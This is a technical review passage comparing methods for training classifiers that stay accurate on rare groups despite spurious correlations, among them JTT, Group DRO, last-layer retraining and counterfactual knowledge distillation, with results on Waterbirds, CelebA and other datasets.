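Choosing models by worst-class accuracy was found to work surprisingly well without any group labels. LaBonte and colleagues later tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and it selected the same balancing method as worst-group accuracy on all three. But it may work poorly when the minority is a tiny part of its class. Blond men make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 6 points of accuracy on that class.

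### Why the same method gains 40 points or none

JTT's advantage over ERM differs greatly between papers, even on the same dataset. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with JTT's gain in points.

| Source | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, JTT | Gain | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, JTT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 33.9 |
| *Correct-N-Contrast* | 62.6% | 83.8% | 21.2 | 47.7% | 81.5% | 33.8 |
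| Garg and colleagues | 63.3% | 86.7% | 23.4 | 40.3% | 81.1% | 40.8 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 0.1 | 79.7% | 75.6% | −4.1 |

The reported results differ mostly for ERM, whose worst-group accuracy varies by 23 points on Waterbirds and 39 on CelebA, while JTT's varies by 3 and 6. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely for good ERM settings and used group labels to choose among them, which left JTT little to improve. Without those labels, a practitioner might not find such a strong ERM model, but JTT also needs them for tuning.

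The four rows are not independent tests. Garg and colleagues took their JTT figures for these datasets from Liu and colleagues, and their ERM figures from other earlier work. Jo and colleagues' JTT figures match those in *Correct-N-Contrast* exactly, so they probably come from the same runs. Copying figures can also change how methods compare. The method that *Correct-N-Contrast* proposes scored 88.5% on Waterbirds, which is 4.7 points above JTT in its own table but only 1.8 points above JTT in the table by Garg and colleagues.

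Even with identical tuning, comparing datasets could not isolate the effect of scarcity, because they also differ in shortcut strength, number of classes, label noise and validation data. *Correct-N-Contrast* came closest to a controlled test by strengthening the link between colour and class in CMNIST, which made the minority steadily rarer. JTT kept a high worst-group accuracy at correlation strengths where ERM failed. But the validation images had random colours throughout, so the minority became scarce only in the training set.

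## Changes to reweighting that have been tested for scarce groups

Reweighting can fail because the network memorises the minority examples, the weights are too extreme, or the error set is poor. Researchers have tested changes for each problem, as well as ways to create new minority examples. Most of the tests kept the standard group sizes, so they give stronger evidence that a change helps than about how few minority examples it needs.

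### Strong regularisation and early stopping

The usual advice to regularise comes largely from Sagawa and colleagues. They trained networks with ERM and Group DRO in three ways: with ordinary settings until the networks fitted the data, with a much stronger penalty on parameter size (often called weight decay), and for only a few epochs. For the stronger penalty, they raised the coefficient from 0.0001, the usual value for a ResNet-50, to 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

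| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. A network that cannot fit every example has to make some mistakes, and mistakes on a tiny group add little to the average loss, which ERM minimises. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, so regularisation can reduce overfitting without pushing the mistakes onto that group. On CelebA, strong regularisation shrank Group DRO's gap between worst-group training and test accuracy from 59 points to 7.

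Sagawa and colleagues report figures in which Group DRO without extra regularisation gained 17 points on Waterbirds, although they write that it brought no improvement. The network they trained had fitted all its training data, so fitting the data does not always cancel the effect of the weights.

The strong penalty did not help the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Even with a tuned penalty and stopping point, drawing equally from every known group gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

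There may be no fixed weights that work as well as Group DRO. When the loss is convex, the Group DRO solution always minimises the weighted average loss for some set of weights. This can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, as an example with two data points and one parameter shows. In that example, the Group DRO solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on either point, but minimising any weighted average leaves one point with a loss of 1.

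The right amount of regularisation also depends on other settings, such as the learning rate. *Rank2Replace* (2026), which proposes a different method for generalising to unfamiliar data, includes tests of Group DRO with weight decay at 0 and 0.1. The higher value raised worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3% at a learning rate of 0.001. Tuning weight decay and learning rate together takes more trials, which is risky when only a few validation images come from the minority.

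*STaR-DRO* (2026), a method for reweighting groups in structured prediction, recommends weight decay between 0.05 and 0.15, with stronger values often better for many sparse groups. It also recommends starting reweighting no earlier than the second epoch, and later when groups are sparser. Before then, a group may have a high loss only because the network has not learned useful features. Reweighting must therefore start late enough to identify the hard groups and stop before the network memorises them.

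When to stop training depends on more than group size. In the digit experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, with ten images per rare class, test accuracy on the rare classes rose much earlier with weights than without. But the timing depended on which digits were rare: the weighted network classified 0 and 1 correctly from the start but took longer with 2 and 3.

### Retraining only the last layer

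A final linear layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so a small balanced dataset may be enough to retrain it. Hill and colleagues investigated why this works and first suspected neural collapse, in which training gives all the training images of a class nearly the same features. Under this explanation, the majority would dominate those features, but the features of held-out images would stay spread out, so training a new last layer on them would give a better boundary.

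Their measurements did not support this explanation. They saw no clear collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layer was also still some way from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Theorems about unlimited training may therefore have little bearing on last-layer retraining as people normally do it.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM model on the held-out data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. As the ratio changed, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely followed that of ERM on Waterbirds (average correlation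 0.93) and CivilComments (above 0.99), but less closely on CelebA (0.74).

Better balance therefore explains most of the benefit, and a scarce minority limits how much balanced data there can be. The 20% of the Waterbirds training set that Hill and colleagues held out would contain about 11 waterbirds on land, so discarding images until all four groups were that size would leave about 45. Equal groups are not always best either, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

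Results also depend on how the data is balanced. On CelebA, DFR did better when it discarded majority images than when it upsampled or upweighted the minority, regardless of how the original network had been balanced. On Waterbirds, discarding examples to balance known groups worked well during full training, but discarding them to balance classes did not.

Weighting keeps all the retraining images, but the weight must be chosen correctly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar tested their formula for the weight on classifying straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the images show it, and on an imbalanced set of aeroplanes and trucks. They retrained each last layer ten times on different samples. The weights below come from their formula and the number of effective features they measured, which was three for straight hair and two for aeroplanes and trucks.

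| Task | Retraining images | Ratio of class sizes | Weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hair | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Straight hair | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Aeroplanes | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Aeroplanes | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |

The best weight in the experiments also increased as the retraining set shrank. But the formula gives a finite weight only when the number of rare examples is more than half the number of effective features, so it gives none for a sample with only one aeroplane. Both tasks concern rare classes, not rare groups within a class.

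AFR, the last-layer method that Jo and colleagues tested under label noise, needs no group labels for retraining. As Hill and colleagues describe it, held-out image $i$ with label $y_i$ receives a weight

$$w_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, $p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives the correct label, and the user tunes $\gamma \geq 0$. Since $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, two images in the same class can differ in weight by a factor of at most $e^\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$, AFR only balances the classes.

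Last-layer retraining fails if the network has not learned useful features. When Garg and colleagues trained only the output layers of their tree and froze the rest of the network, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.0% to 42.3% on Waterbirds and from 72.9% to 0.8% on the coloured digits. DFR, by contrast, starts from a network that has already trained on the task. Even then, with eight images per group, DFR barely changed worst-group accuracy on half of the datasets Delzer and Bender tested.

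Better pretrained features do not necessarily make DFR more effective. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) applied DFR to 1,000 tissue images from Camelyon17. For a small network trained from scratch, DFR raised the average of the four groups' accuracies from 55.3% to 71.9%. With fixed features from UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images, DFR raised the average only from 70.6% to 73.6%.

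### Capped weights and geometric-mean resampling

Very large weights can make training unstable. In the tree that Garg and colleagues use, each class splits into easy and hard leaves, and the hard leaves are usually much smaller. They rebalance the leaves in one of three ways. With $N$ training examples, $K$ leaves and $n_j$ examples in leaf $j$, capped weighting multiplies the loss of each example in that leaf by

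$$w_j = \min\left(40,\ \frac{N}{K n_j}\right)$$

All leaves too large for the cap to affect have the same total weight, $N/K$. In a leaf small enough for the cap to apply, each example has weight 40, so the leaf's total weight is $40n_j$ and shrinks with the number of examples. With four leaves, the cap applies to any leaf with less than about 0.6% of the data, or 30 images in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. The cap therefore keeps a handful of examples from dominating training by giving the smallest groups less influence.

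The other two ways change how many examples each epoch uses. Downsampling draws a fresh random sample from every leaf, as large as the smallest leaf. Geometric-mean resampling instead draws

$$\bar{n} = (n_1 n_2 \cdots n_K)^{1/K}$$

examples from each leaf, repeating examples from small leaves and leaving out some from large ones. The table shows what would happen if the four leaves matched the true groups in Waterbirds.

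| Method | Images per epoch | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights, capped at 40 | 4,795 | 56, each with weight 21.4 | 3,498, each with weight 0.34 |
| Downsampling | 224 | 56, each used once | 56, newly drawn each epoch |
| Geometric mean | about 1,770 | 56, each used about 8 times | about 442, newly drawn each epoch |

Over many epochs, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land under all three methods. Geometric-mean resampling makes each epoch less repetitive than full upsampling, but only a cap that takes effect reduces the minority's relative weight or the sampling noise from having just 56 images.

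Garg and colleagues say that the geometric mean minimises the largest factor by which any leaf grows or shrinks. This is true for two leaves but not always for more. If the leaves matched the four CelebA groups, the method would repeat each image of a blond man about 14 times. Drawing about 10,000 images from each group would keep the largest factor to about 7.

They capped the weights for Waterbirds and skin lesions, because those datasets are too small to discard much data. For both digit datasets, they used geometric-mean resampling. On CelebA, the weights reached the cap in every minority leaf and made training unstable, so they downsampled instead. They explain these choices but do not report accuracies for the alternatives, so we cannot tell from their results how much a cap or the geometric mean helps.

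The complete tree, tuned without group labels, had higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on Waterbirds (88.0% against 86.7%) and CelebA (86.1% against 81.1%). It did slightly worse on the coloured digits (72.9% against 74.5%), whose minority groups average 13 images. The tree merges any hard leaf with fewer than 20 training examples into its easy neighbour, so a minority of eight would stay in a separate hard leaf only if that leaf also contained at least 12 other misclassified examples.

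### Corrupting the first model's input

JTT's error set is most useful when the first model relies on the shortcut alone. Puli and colleagues encourage this by corrupting the images to obscure the features that define the class. One method cuts each image into small squares and shuffles them, which destroys a bird's shape but leaves patches of water or forest. Another hides the centre of the image, where the bird usually is. They also try filtering out low spatial frequencies and blanking out pixels by brightness.

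They tested the corruptions in JTT on Waterbirds. Their chest X-ray experiment used a different method, NURD, which weights each example by

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid T(x))}$$

where $T(x)$ is the corrupted image and $p(y \mid T(x))$ is the probability that the first model gives the recorded label $y$. An example that contradicts the shortcut has a low probability and so receives a large weight.

The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the images with enlarged hearts came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from another, and the test set reversed this pattern. The table shows worst-group accuracy for JTT and average test accuracy for NURD.

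| Input to the first model | JTT, Waterbirds | NURD, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 86.5% | – |
| Shuffled squares | 89.0% | 77.0% |
| Centre hidden | 88.2% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Pixels removed by brightness | 87.0% | 71.0% |
| Random crops | 75.0% | 59.9% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 69.0% |
| Known source of the X-ray | – | 81.7% |
| No reweighting (ERM) | 72.0% | 65.3% |

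The gains for JTT were at most 2.5 points. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, their 642 test images give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The gains on X-rays were larger, but a tenth of the images in each class went against the shortcut, so the minority was not especially scarce.

A corruption must hide the class feature while preserving the shortcut. Random crops and noise were not designed to do this, and JTT lost more than 11 points with either. Puli and colleagues choose the type and strength of corruption on validation data, which for JTT requires group labels. The search can fall back on the original images if they are included as candidates and the validation data has enough minority images for a reliable comparison.

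Puli and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the weighting that NURD uses. Let $p_\perp$ be the distribution in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and $p_T$ the one that the corrupted images produce. Then

$$\|p_\perp - p_T\|_1 \leq m\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square difference between the first model's probabilities and those based on the shortcut alone, and $m$ is the root-mean-square value of $1/p(y \mid T(x))$, both taken under $p_\perp$.

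Rare groups make $m$ large. With two balanced classes and a minority share $s$, $m$ is about $0.7/s$ when the first model closely follows the shortcut. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.14 if the minority makes up 5% of the data and 7 if it makes up 0.1%. The distance cannot exceed 2, so a bound of 7 guarantees nothing. The method might still work in that case, but the theorem would give a useful bound only if the first model's probabilities were much more accurate. Measuring $\epsilon$ would also require labels for the shortcut.

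### Generating minority examples

Bender and colleagues describe a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, which turns majority images into minority ones. Unlike the changes above, it gives the network new minority images.

1. Start with a trained classifier and choose a different target class for each training image.
2. Use an image generator to change the image as little as possible until the classifier predicts the target class.
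3. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

Suppose a classifier uses gender to predict hair colour. The generator may turn a blond woman into a blond man so that the classifier stops predicting "blond". The teacher still labels the new image "blond", so it joins the minority group. In the paper's text, the method also adds images in which the class feature itself changed and gives them the target label, but the pseudocode leaves these images out.

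After each round, Bender and colleagues measure feedback accuracy, the share of changed validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. They use it to choose the best round. This avoids relying on a few minority validation images, but it makes the choice depend on the teacher.

The main experiment used 1,000 images for each task except Follicles, with a correlation of 0.96 between the shortcut and the class. If the shortcut and the class are each evenly split, this leaves about ten images in each of the two minority groups. The table shows the average of the group accuracies, which can hide a poor result in one group.

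| Task | No correction | Generated variations without a teacher | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| CelebA Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA Blond | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
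| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual distillation beat Group DRO and DFR on all five tasks, although those two methods had the correct group labels. Simply generating variations of the training images helped much less, and didn't improve results on three tasks. These results do not independently confirm those of Delzer and Bender, since the papers share two authors and some of the figures are identical.

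Bender and colleagues also varied the sample size and the strength of the correlation on Squares and CelebA Smiling. At a correlation of 0.96, counterfactual distillation worked well with 1,000 images and improved with more. DFR did poorly with small samples and improved faster as they grew, but it stayed behind. With the sample fixed at 1,000 images, DFR deteriorated sharply as the correlation strengthened, while counterfactual distillation remained very stable on Squares and fairly stable on CelebA Smiling. Counterfactual distillation still worked at a correlation of 1, when the minority groups were empty and DFR could not run.

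The method also improved the classifier when there was no shortcut correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that some of the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge of other, unknown shortcuts. In most of their experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Someone with only ten minority images would not have such a network, so these results probably overstate how well the method works with the original data alone.

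A human teacher needs to understand the images but not machine learning. Bender and colleagues consider human feedback impractical for large experiments because these could require thousands of judgements. They also tested an automatic teacher that checked whether the changes fell inside a mask of the relevant image region, but someone has to supply those masks. All three teachers helped on Squares at a correlation of 0.6. Careless judgements can do serious harm, since a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

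The results depend as much on the generator as on the teacher. Replacing the generator with each of three older ones on three tasks improved on the uncorrected classifier in four of nine cases, made no difference in three and did worse in two. Bender and colleagues attribute these failures to generators that tend to change small parts of the image, fail to reach the target class or produce too little variety. Another problem is that a generator trained on the same biased images as the classifier may have had few or no examples of the combination it needs to create.

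Some shortcuts can be added to images without a generator. Le and colleagues, for example, pasted coloured patches beside malignant lesions. They did not need a teacher to assess these images, because a patch outside the lesion does not change the diagnosis.
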